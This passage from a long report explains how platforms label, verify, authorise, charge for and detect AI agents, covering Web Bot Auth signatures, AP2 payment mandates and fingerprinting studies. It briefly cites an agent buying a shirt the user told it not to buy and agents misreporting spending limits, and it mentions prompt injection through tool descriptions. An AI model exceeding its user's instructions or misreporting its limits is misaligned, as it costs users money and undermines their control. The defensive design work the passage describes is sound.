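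The usual reply is that compulsory registration makes concealment an offence in itself. X's developer guide, for example, prohibits "hiding bot identity" as well as impersonating humans. Bluesky gives up this advantage by making the label voluntary. That may be one reason why, when astral100 wrote, the platform had not acted against either of the accounts that ignored the volunteer.

Making it an offence not to label a bot deters only operators who expect to be caught. If a platform detects few undeclared bots, the rule mostly affects people who would have labelled their bots anyway, and it can leave them worse off. In 2026, Bluesky's moderators suspended a clearly labelled question-and-answer bot called Amebo on its first day at a conference and gave no reason. Its creator appealed, heard nothing and opened a backup account before the original came back. One suspension doesn't show that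 Bluesky targets labelled bots, and the moderators may have had an unrelated reason. Still, an operator who read about it could conclude that the label mainly makes a bot easier to find.

Widespread labelling also makes undisclosed bots more convincing, because once most bots on a site carry a label, readers will tend to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person. The Assembly committee argued the opposite in support of AB 410. It conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose, but argued that everyone else's disclosures would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how often the platform catches undisclosed bots. If it rarely does, a missing label shouldn't reassure anyone, and the platform would do well to tell users that.

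Labels help most with operators who are neither deceptive nor especially careful. One Bluesky account that posts about worker cooperatives describes itself as an autonomous bot in its profile text but doesn't carry the label. Software that filters bots by the label will miss this account, and at least one reader found it hard to recognise as AI. The operator may not know that the label exists, or may think the profile text is enough. A reminder at signup could fix that, or the platform could set the label itself, as X does for its newer bot accounts.

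### When a person and an agent share an account

An account label can mislead readers when a person and an agent both post from the account. Huffman told Reddit's users that when they see [App], "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person," and X's help page says that a labelled account is not run by a human. Neither statement is true of an account where a cyclist chats about gears and an agent answers questions about road closures. If the account is labelled, readers will take the cyclist's own jokes for a machine's, and if it isn't, a stranger may thank the cyclist for an explanation of a detour that the agent wrote.

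The rules handle accounts shared by a person and an agent badly. Reddit's solution is a separate account for the agent, which defeats the purpose of an agent that acts as its user. X's consent rule for outside apps protects the account holder but does not inform readers. X also bans all automation through its website, so users have no permitted way to declare a browsing agent there. California's definition covers an account only if "substantially all" of its activity is automated, so an account whose owner writes a third of the posts probably falls outside the statute. AB 410 kept the same phrase. Article 50 fits shared accounts better because it applies to the AI system's interaction with a person, regardless of who owns the account.

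Labelling individual posts would be more accurate than labelling whole accounts. Reddit did something similar for apps on its own platform until March 31, 2026, labelling their posts but not their profiles. Ending this practice made shared use of an account harder to represent. Bluesky's underlying standard allows labels on individual posts as well as on accounts. A platform can label an agent's posts itself if the agent uses an official interface with its own key, but if the agent types into the user's browser, the platform has to rely on the agent or the user to disclose which posts the agent made.

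Someone would also have to decide how much an agent can contribute before a post counts as the agent's. Medium and DeviantArt have already drawn similar lines in their content rules. Medium requires disclosure of any AI-generated text but exempts grammar checkers, help with outlines and fact-checking, while DeviantArt excuses a "small, insignificant" AI component in a picture that is mainly the user's own work. An agent that drafts a reply for the cyclist to read and approve falls somewhere between a spelling checker and a ghostwriter. One workable test is whether a person read the post before it went out, because that person can then answer for what it says. Until platforms offer a label for this, the cyclist can end each of the agent's replies with a sentence saying that an agent wrote it. This would inform people who read the reply, but software that filters by label would miss it.

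## Verifying which agent is calling: signed requests

Any program can put ChatGPT's name in its user-agent string, so a platform that wants to label, limit or admit a particular agent needs better evidence of who is calling. At a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare listed the methods in use. The minutes list a weakness beside each one (IETF, 2025).

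An agent built on Chromium may need to identify itself as Chrome in its user-agent string so that pages display properly, even if its developer would like sites to see the agent's own name.

Published address lists are harder to fake, but an agent on rented cloud servers uses the cloud company's addresses. The company publishes them as its own, the agent's developer publishes them again, and little in either list ties an address to that developer rather than to another tenant. Dedicated addresses cost money, take specialist knowledge to buy, and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Sites can also look up the name registered for an address (reverse DNS), but Nottingham noted that this causes operational problems.

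A shared secret, such as an API key, works well between two parties that already deal with each other. But a browsing agent goes wherever its user sends it, so its developer would need an arrangement with every site it might visit. If the developer gave them all the same secret, any site could leak it or use it to pose as the agent.

### How signing works

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google (2026), describes Web Bot Auth, a scheme that needs no prior arrangement. An IETF working group adopted the text as an official draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's document history (2026). It is not yet a standard, and details may change.

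The scheme uses pairs of keys. The agent's developer signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone may have the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. A site that checks the agent's signatures therefore can't pose as the agent, though it could if the two shared a secret key.

The developer puts the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed path on its own website. When the agent visits another site, it uses the private key to sign a few facts about the request, including the domain it is visiting and the developer's web address. It attaches the result in three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. The site reads the developer's address from the headers, fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests. The site then follows its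 own policy, which may be to serve the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

The key normally belongs to the agent's provider. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI, not the person who typed the instruction. A company that runs its own agent on its own servers could publish its own key.

### One signed request, line by line

Suppose the owner of the bicycle with the squealing brake sends a cloud-based agent to read the forum thread at 9:00 UTC on December 1, 2026. The request might look like this, with the long random strings cut short:

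```
GET /threads/4127 HTTP/1.1
Host: forum.example
Signature-Agent: agent="https://helper.example"
Signature-Input: agent=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="agent");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796115900;keyid="q8Zt...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: agent=:Vd3k...:
```

The first two lines appear in any web request. They ask the server at forum.example for thread 4127.

`Signature-Agent` gives the address where the developer publishes its keys. A request can carry several signatures, so the label "agent" before the equals sign connects this line to the two below it. The line is an unverified claim until the forum has verified the request with a key published at that address, and Meunier and Major forbid sites to base any policy on it before then.

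`Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers. `@authority` is the forum's domain, `@path` is the thread's location on the site, and the third item is the developer's address from the line above. Because the signature covers that address, replacing it with another developer's makes the check fail. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are five minutes apart. `keyid` is a short code computed from the public key, which lets the forum find that key in a directory that holds several. The tag marks the signature as Web Bot Auth, because programs also sign web requests for other purposes.

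The last line holds the signature. The forum assembles the same list of facts from the request it received and checks the signature against that list. If someone has changed the thread number in transit, the check fails.

The check can also be inconclusive. If the developer's server is down and the forum has no stored copy of the key, the forum can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to record this case separately from successes and failures, and neither to trust the agent nor to accuse it of fraud because of it.

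### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the forum knows that someone who holds a key published at helper.example signed those facts. It does not know who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorised what it is doing. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures, then move to another domain when sites block the first. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest developers who want sites to recognise their agents from one visit to the next. It gives the forum a dependable name for its own records, so the forum can count a year of considerate visits, or one night of 40,000 requests, for or against the right agent.

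The signature also doesn't identify the user. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, puts end-user authentication out of scope, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, because sites could use it to track that person. A site therefore can't tell from the signature whether a ChatGPT request comes from a spammer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "Intermediary", the category for bots that end users can control. Platforms build separate permission systems to decide whether a user may let an agent act in an account.

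Signatures could still help with labelling when a person and an agent share an account. If the agent signs the request that submits a reply, the forum can label that reply without labelling the whole account.

A site that doesn't record where each key came from can misidentify the sender even when the signature is valid. Suppose a spammer publishes a key at spam.example, and the forum stores it under its short code alone. The spammer then signs a request with that key but gives OpenAI's address in the headers. The forum finds the key, the signature checks out, and the forum blames OpenAI for the spam. OpenAI has no way to notice, because the forum never contacted its server. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key by both its short code and the address where it was published.

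Most requests carry no signature. A missing signature doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or evasive, because people's browsers and many honest bots don't sign their requests.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature travels with the request, so anyone who can read the request can copy the signature and reuse it. What they can do with the copy depends on what the signature covers. Under the draft, an agent has to sign only the destination domain and its developer's address. That signature works for any page on the domain, and for posting as well as reading, until it expires. Someone who copied the signature from the bicycle owner's harmless request could use it to send spam that appears to come from helper.example. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and that agents produce a fresh one for each request.

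The sample request is safer than the minimum because a copy works only for thread 4127 and only for five minutes. Signing the request method too would stop anyone from turning a request to read the thread into a request to post in it. To protect the text of a post, the agent also has to sign a checksum of the content. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. An agent that writes on forums ought to include the checksum, or someone who intercepts the request could replace the agent's answer about brakes with an advertisement.

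Encryption keeps most outsiders from reading requests, but the companies that relay them can still do so. *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures* (Hoyland and Patton) describes two attacks that such companies could carry out. In one, a proxy service between the agent and the site saves a signed request and sends it again later. A nonce, a random value that the site accepts only once, prevents this. In the other, a site uses two hosting companies, and one of them forwards the agent's request to the other. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the second company has no record of what the first, which is the attacker, has already received.

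Hoyland and Patton propose mixing into the signature a value that only the two ends of an encrypted connection know, so that a copied request would fail on any other connection. But an honest agent's request would also fail if it passed through a proxy that opens its own connection to the site. They ask whether the attack matters enough to justify the trouble. For a hobby forum it probably doesn't, since the attacker gains little beyond reading public pages under someone else's name. It would matter more if sites charged agents, say, $0.02 a request, because a dishonest hosting company could run up a developer's bill.

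A stolen private key does more damage than a copied request, since the thief can sign any request. The scheme has no way to revoke a key. The developer can delete the public key from its directory, but a site that has stored a copy may keep accepting it until the copy expires. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep copies for a day.

Signing probably suits agents that run in their developer's cloud better than those that run on a user's computer, because the private key must stay secret. If every copy of a desktop agent contained the developer's key, a determined user could extract it and sign requests in the developer's name. Giving each installation its own key would avoid that, but each key would then come close to identifying a person. The developer's servers could instead sign every request remotely, though this would let the developer see which sites the user visits.

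### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI was an early adopter of signed requests. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found signature headers on a request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the method and path as well as the domain, included a nonce and expired after an hour. By mid-2026 the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work was also signing its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Both used an older form of the `Signature-Agent` line. Meunier and Major let sites accept that form but require signers to send the newer one, so a site that writes its own checker may have to handle both.

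Google has moved more slowly. It added Google-Agent, a user-agent name for agents that act at a user's request, to its crawling documentation on March 20, 2026, and instructions for checking signatures on May 4, according to the documentation's *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some Google-Agent requests are signed, so a site that refused all unsigned ones would turn away genuine requests. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings.

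Google says that the major bot-detection services, content delivery networks and web firewalls support the scheme. Cloudflare's bot directory marks ChatGPT's agent as "Verified" and lists the address of its keys. A site can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek had done by November 2025. Its engineers warned about small mistakes that make a genuine signature fail, such as including search terms in the path, adding a second pair of quotation marks or assuming that the signed items always come in the same order. They found such errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the results with their own. A volunteer-run forum is more likely to leave the checking to a service.

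### Agent cards and registries

A verified address like helper.example means little to a site owner who has never heard of it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that developers also publish a "Signature Agent Card", a small file that describes the agent. A card can include:

- the agent's name, a page about it and a contact address
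- where to find its keys
- the name it answers to in robots.txt and which of that file's instructions it follows
- how many requests a site should expect per second
- what the developer does with the data
- whether a user starts its requests ("fetcher") or it scans the web by itself ("crawler")

An agent that checks road closures every morning because its operator once told it to doesn't fit either of the last two values well.

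In this proposal, a registry is a list of addresses where sites can find cards. Anyone can publish one, for example as a file on GitHub, or keep one private for approved readers. The cards contain only what developers say about themselves, and nearly every field is optional. A site can compare the promised request rate with its own logs, but it can't see whether its pages end up in a training set. The contact address may be the most useful entry, because it would give moderators somewhere to send complaints.

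Developers also need a website to publish their keys on, and some hobbyists don't have one. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes directories hosted by a third party. This would make signing easier for small developers, but it would give the host a good deal of power, because whoever controls the address decides which keys count as the agent's.

### Who decides which agents to trust

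Each site can decide for itself which signed agents to admit, but many owners will leave the decision to the company that protects their site. Cloudflare, for example, keeps a directory of verified bots, and its employees helped write both the signing draft and the registry proposal. A forum owner who accepts Cloudflare's settings lets Cloudflare choose which agents get in. If most owners do the same, a few such companies could shut developers they don't recognise out of much of the web.

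One argument for signing is that the existing system already favours large companies. Developers must pay for dedicated IP addresses, while a key pair costs nothing to create and works from any network. A student's agent can sign on the same technical terms as OpenAI's. At the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montreal, Meunier said that fair access to the internet for bots was one aim, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Cloudflare has also argued that sites should care less about whether a visitor is a bot than about its conduct, such as whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the traffic it sends back. Signatures would help a site judge each crawler on its own record.

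Several people at the Montreal meeting were unconvinced. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks the prices an anonymous shopper sees. If it has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also expected evasive bots and detectors to keep competing regardless, in which case the scheme's main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers." Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour and urged the group to focus on independent developers with few resources, saying commercial ones would be fine. Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations build up over time and could concentrate power among a few bots. The chairs conceded that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter, which the IETF had approved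 12 days earlier.

OpenAI's and Google's instructions give the fast-lane worry some support, since they explain how to put each company's agents on an allowlist, a list of visitors that a site's defences let through. The charter also became milder on this point. A *DRAFT Charter* ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients, but under the approved text, the group should take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" and address effects on the web's openness.

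Background slides for the IETF meeting identify two ways power could become concentrated, through decisions about which bots to admit and through control of their identities. Web Bot Auth limits the second risk fairly well because it relies on ordinary domain names, which no single company has to issue. Admission decisions are harder to decentralise. If a forum allows every signed agent 100 pages an hour, a scraper can register 50 domains and take 5,000. The forum's obvious defence is to trust only domains with an established record, which favours OpenAI over a developer who started last week. John Levine compared the problem to spam, where reputation systems for email senders are still imperfect after three decades.

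*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a scheme meant to limit scrapers without identifying anyone. A developer first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the developer meets its policy, for instance by being a registered company or paying $100. The anchor then issues an endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns which anchor vouched for the agent but not which agent it is, and issues a credential with a usage limit. The agent can redeem its endorsement at that site only once in a set period, so it can't keep coming back for a new allowance.

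Under this system a shop couldn't use the credential to single out a price-comparison bot, and a housing site couldn't use it to block a bot that looks for discrimination, although either might still recognise the bot by its IP address or its fingerprint, the set of traits that can identify a visitor. The drawback is that the site can't keep a list of banned agents or audit what a particular agent has done. Much of the gatekeeping also moves to the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes would prefer a small number of them, so that developers don't have to register repeatedly, and they suggest that a large content delivery network might run its own. Such a network could refuse to endorse a developer at all, but it would find it harder to exclude that developer from just one customer's site.

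The two camps overlap. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* makes a similar argument about human visitors, that a site needs to know only whether a visitor stays within a reasonable limit. It opposes systems in which a few hardware and operating-system makers decide which devices can use the web, and Mozilla is designing its alternative with Cloudflare. The working group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes each to signatures and anonymous credentials, six weeks before the group adopted the signature draft. Rescorla and Barnes describe their own proposal as early work that has not yet had significant security analysis. A site that wants to recognise agents today therefore has to rely on signatures, and needs a policy for signed agents it doesn't know.

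## Granting access: official interfaces, delegated permission and payment

Birch (2026) tells merchants in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that knowing who placed an order now means knowing which agent placed it, whom the agent was acting for, and whether that person told it to place the order. Signing identifies only the agent, so platforms need some form of delegated permission to verify the customer and the instruction.

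### Lending an agent part of an account

Many websites delegate access through OAuth, a protocol that lets an outside program use part of an account without learning the password. Suppose a cyclist wants an agent to look up which brake pads they bought last year. The agent sends the cyclist to the shop's own login page. After the cyclist signs in, the shop lists the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading past orders and adding items to a basket. If the cyclist agrees, the shop issues an access token, a string that the agent attaches to each request. The shop checks which permissions go with the token and refuses everything else, so the agent can find last year's pads but can't change the delivery address. Either the cyclist or the shop can cancel the token without changing the password.

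A browsing agent in the owner's logged-in browser has the owner's session cookie, so it can do everything the owner can do on the site. The site can't narrow that access, or end it without logging out the owner.

Meta's Muse uses both methods. Customers can connect their accounts at some of Meta's partners, while at others Muse navigates the website, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them, and that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These limits resemble those of a token, but Meta enforces them. A shop whose pages Muse browses can't tell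 whether the customer allowed Muse to buy or only to look.

Tokens have a weakness: they usually permit kinds of action rather than particular tasks. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using a token the user approved weeks earlier that still permits checkout. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. Each record is accurate, but nothing connects them. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking those records across companies.

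One remedy is to ask the user again before important actions, and Meta requires separate approval for each purchase. But people may stop reading the requests. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic linked to "approval fatigue." The figure suggests that a prompt for every small action would add little safety, though it doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Meta's executives told Axios that they had the risk of approval fatigue in mind.

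### Tool interfaces for agents

An agent with a token still needs a way to find out what it can ask the platform to do. Official interfaces traditionally came with documentation, which programmers used to write separate code for each site. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, as a standard way to connect language models to data and tools. A platform runs a server that gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The hobby forum could offer tools to search threads, read one and submit a reply, but leave out private messages. The agent's model uses the descriptions to pick a tool, and the forum's ordinary code carries out the request.

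WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts the list of tools in the web page itself. An agent in the visitor's browser can then call "add to basket" instead of looking for the button. This should prevent some mistakes, but the agent still works inside the visitor's login, so WebMCP places no new limits on it.

A platform can keep a cleaner record of what agents do through tools, because it can tie each call to a token. Tools also create another opening for prompt injection, since the model reads whatever a server's tool descriptions contain. A browsing agent can bypass tools, as it can any official interface, by opening the web page instead.

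### One purchase, from instruction to check

When an agent buys something, a shop and a card company are also involved, and the purchase may be disputed. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such purchases, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how it works. For example, the bicycle owner might tell an agent to buy a certain model of brake pad for at most $30, then leave for work.

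The agent turns the instruction into two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate describes what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate describes what it may pay. At this stage both are "open", meaning they set limits without naming a particular order. They contain the agent's public key, so another program that copied them couldn't use them.

The agent passes the mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The screen shows the owner the limits and returns signed mandates once the owner approves them. AP2 requires ordinary code here because it treats the agent as a potential attacker that might misreport the limits it wrote.

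The agent then finds the pads for $24, and the shop sends a signed order. The agent writes a "closed" version of each mandate for this one order, includes a hash (a short code computed from the shop's signed order) and signs each mandate with its own key. If anyone changes the price or the item afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

Next, the agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the owner's payment details. That company compares $24 with the $30 limit and releases a credential for the payment. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandates to the shop, whose software checks that:

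- the signatures lead back to an approval the shop accepts
- the hash matches the order the shop issued
- the order meets every limit in the open mandate it received

If a check fails, the shop must refuse and return a receipt with the error. Otherwise its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the money. The shop and the processor both issue receipts, which the parties can use in a later dispute. The shop never needs the payment mandate, so a $30 limit placed there can stay hidden from a shop that might otherwise raise its price to $29.99.

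The procedure would have stopped the shirt purchase, because no mandate would have permitted it. It does less to prevent misunderstandings. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so an agent that looks up the wrong pad for the bicycle can write the wrong model into the mandate. If the owner approves it without noticing, every later check will succeed even though the pads don't fit. The signed records would at least show where the mistake was introduced.

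Two other details weaken the proof. AP2 lets shops and payment companies accept approvals signed by an agent provider on a trusted list instead of by the user. A shop that does so relies on the provider's claim that the user agreed. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to prevent it from buying twice on one approval. But that rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 treats agents as untrusted. A credential provider that keeps a record of the mandates it has already honoured would be a better safeguard.

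### What the card networks and OpenAI do differently

Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own signing key, which the agent uses to sign its requests to shops, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop checks the signature. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that each request also indicates whether the agent is looking for product details or making a purchase.

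Mastercard's Agent Pay also begins with a signed web request. Under the company's *Agentic commerce framework*, the shop's content delivery network checks the request, and the agent then types a special token into the ordinary card form. The shop doesn't have to write new code. In March 2026, Mastercard published a separate open specification, *Verifiable Intent*, for evidence of what the customer wanted. It works much like AP2's mandates, with a chain that runs from a credential provider to the customer, who sets limits, and then to the agent.

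OpenAI built its Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe. In the first version, the payment company issued a token that worked for one shop, up to a set amount, for a short time, and the shopper didn't sign a mandate.

| Scheme | Who signs what | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The shop signs the order, the user or a trusted provider signs the limits, and the agent signs the final mandates | Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys |
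| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its requests to the shop | Live agent payments in Europe since July, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | The agent signs its requests, and the user's signed limits can accompany the payment | All of Mastercard's European card issuers enabled |
| OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment company issues a limited token | OpenAI withdrew its main use, Instant Checkout, in March |

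The European figures, which Birch collected, come from Visa and Mastercard and measure readiness more than use. A bank that has enabled Agent Pay may have no customers who use it. Instant Checkout shows that availability doesn't guarantee use. OpenAI launched it inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with Etsy as the first partner, and it lasted five months, Vaughn wrote for the news site Forkast. According to TechRound, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were using AI tools of this kind, and OpenAI found that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't complete purchases there. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* observes that most merchants with apps inside ChatGPT now appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since formed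 a partnership with Mastercard that includes Agent Pay.

Muse has done better, at least by Meta's account. Birch cites the company's statement that shopping is its most common use so far and that purchases average over $200. One likely reason is that shops don't have to sign up for anything before Muse can buy from them. Stripe says that Muse can pay at more than a million businesses through its Link wallet, and that elsewhere Link supplies a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. But that card gives the shop only an ordinary card number, which doesn't carry the customer's instruction, so in a dispute the shop still has the unconnected records Luitel describes.

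The card industry is working to close this gap. PYMNTS reports in *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to show the parties to a card payment what the customer authorised. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also trying to make their protocols work together. A small shop would be sensible to let its payment processor handle this, which AP2 expressly allows.

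### Charging for access

X charges for each post read or published through its API. In February 2026 it ended free access for everyone except public-utility apps and gave active users of its free plan a single $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Reading a post costs $0.005, according to Czuryszkiewicz's *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (2026), so the voucher was enough to read 2,000 posts. An agent would spend $2 reading a 400-post discussion to summarise it. Publishing a post costs $0.015, or $0.20 if it contains a link, according to Partridge's *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026*.

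X's pricing page caps these plans at 3 million post reads a month, which would cost $15,000 at that rate, but its Enterprise page still gives the cap as 2 million. Developers can set a spending limit, which is useful if an agent fetches the same discussion in a loop, although X normally doesn't charge twice for the same post within a day.

X's current pricing is probably an improvement for hobbyists. Its older paid plans cost $200 and $5,000, as Duong notes, while an experiment may now cost a few dollars. But a successful experiment may outgrow the cheap plan, and X's terms let the company suspend a developer at any time and require an application for an Enterprise plan, whose price X negotiates. A developer therefore can't work out from the public prices what a popular agent would cost to run.

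X charges developers $0.001 per item, a fifth of the usual price for reading a post, to fetch their own posts, bookmarks and followers. The discount applies only if the user owns the developer app, so it helps people who build their own agents but not customers who use someone else's agent.

Reddit mostly restricts access instead of charging for it by usage. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company has put $1 million into helping developers move to its own platform. That is about $71 for each of the roughly 14,000 apps that were registering, if spread evenly. Reddit last tightened access in 2023, when a price rise forced the popular app Apollo to close and set off a protest across the site. The new platform suits a moderation bot that works only on Reddit, but not a personal agent that checks six forums for its user, because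 the developer can't rebuild the agent inside every site it visits.

Crawlers don't have accounts to bill, so charging them needs another method. Cloudflare announced one, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. The site owner sets a price per request. When a crawler asks for a page, the server can answer with the price and the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or leave without the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site. Signed requests help Cloudflare bill the right developer.

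At an invented but plausible price of $0.002 a page, a crawler that copied 40,000 forum pages would owe $80. That might help with the server bill but would hardly replace lost advertising revenue. Unless the forum owner sets different terms for each, a search engine that sends readers back to the forum pays the same rate as a company that takes the text for training. Only crawlers that identify themselves pay the charge. Charging for on-demand visits is harder to justify, because the bicycle owner could have read the brake thread personally for free.

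### Who chooses the agent

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it entirely. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to GeekWire's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). These are reasonable concerns about software that has a customer's login. Amazon also has a commercial concern, because sponsored results are of little use to an agent comparing products. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter.

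Platforms have the strongest reason to limit agents to narrow official access when an agent could harm people other than its user, for example by reading friends' private messages or posting to strangers at scale. Access tokens let the platform block those actions and trace the ones it permits. The reason is weaker when an agent only fetches what its user can already see. A platform that refuses even that is protecting its control over how people use the site, and users who want to choose their own agent have a fair complaint.

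Shikiar, in *Why trust in AI agents requires open standards*, argues that agents need a verifiable identity, limits set by the user and authority that the user can withdraw, and that no single company should run the system. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which stands to gain influence from such standards. The argument is sound, but an open format for permissions doesn't help an agent if the largest shops won't accept it. OAuth, which Shikiar offers as the precedent, has been an open standard for years, yet a developer normally still has to register with each platform before that platform's users can approve anything, and the platform can refuse. Mastercard likewise lets only registered agents transact.

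A platform could separate the two decisions by letting any agent with a user's approval read that user's own data and prepare an order, within modest limits, and vetting only agents that spend money or contact strangers. The platform would give up some control and probably see some fraud. X's cheap rate for a developer's own data is a small step in that direction. Smaller shops may go further without being asked. A bicycle shop that sells brake pads has little reason to care whose agent sends the order, provided the payment is good and the pads aren't returned.

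## Detecting agents that do not declare themselves

Signing requests is voluntary, and many agents don't do it. Wang and colleagues name OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as examples. A site has to recognise such agents by comparing the fingerprints of their connection, browser and behaviour with those of known agents and of people.

The evidence arrives in that order. Suppose the bicycle owner sends a browsing agent, running in the owner's copy of Chrome, to answer a question in the brake thread. The forum first receives the network address, then the details of the encrypted connection. Once the page loads, a script can examine the browser, and after that it can record how the visitor scrolls, clicks and types.

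### The connection

Reputation services sort IP addresses by whether they belong to a data centre and whether anyone has reported them for abuse. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents and several simpler bots to test websites and recorded 1,383 visits. One such service classed 88% of the addresses behind ChatGPT's agent as data-centre addresses. The figure was 2% for the cloud version of Browser Use and 1% for that of Skyvern, because both companies route traffic through home connections. Agents running on the researchers' computers used the researchers' own addresses, and the service flagged none of them.

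Sites can also check how a visitor's software sets up encryption. Before a browser and a site can encrypt anything, the browser sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, so a site can condense the message into a short code and compare it with codes it has seen before. This code is called a TLS fingerprint, after the protocol that secures web connections. It works well against crude bots, since a simple script that copies Chrome's user-agent string will usually still send a message unlike Chrome's.

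ChatGPT's agent had a code that no other visitor shared. Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw both used the copy of Chrome on the researchers' computers, so they had the same codes as a person using that browser. A code can also reflect the machine instead of the agent. Kang and colleagues found that the order of encryption methods divided their six agents into two groups, but they think this was probably due to the hardware each agent ran on.

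Fayolle and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It identified the type of visitor correctly 60% of the time from addresses alone, 45% from TLS fingerprints alone, and 81% from both together. It recognised the cloud agents perfectly, and its mistakes were among visitors on the researchers' own machines. The bicycle owner's agent would probably get past these checks, because everything the forum has measured so far belongs to the owner.

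### The browser

A script on the page can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts, plugins and number of processor cores. Cloud agents tend to stand out because they run on standardised virtual machines. Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Fayolle and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, an odd combination for a home computer. But ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, so sites have little need to detect it this way.

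Contradictions are another clue. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of Browser Use's requests combined headers in ways that a real browser would not.

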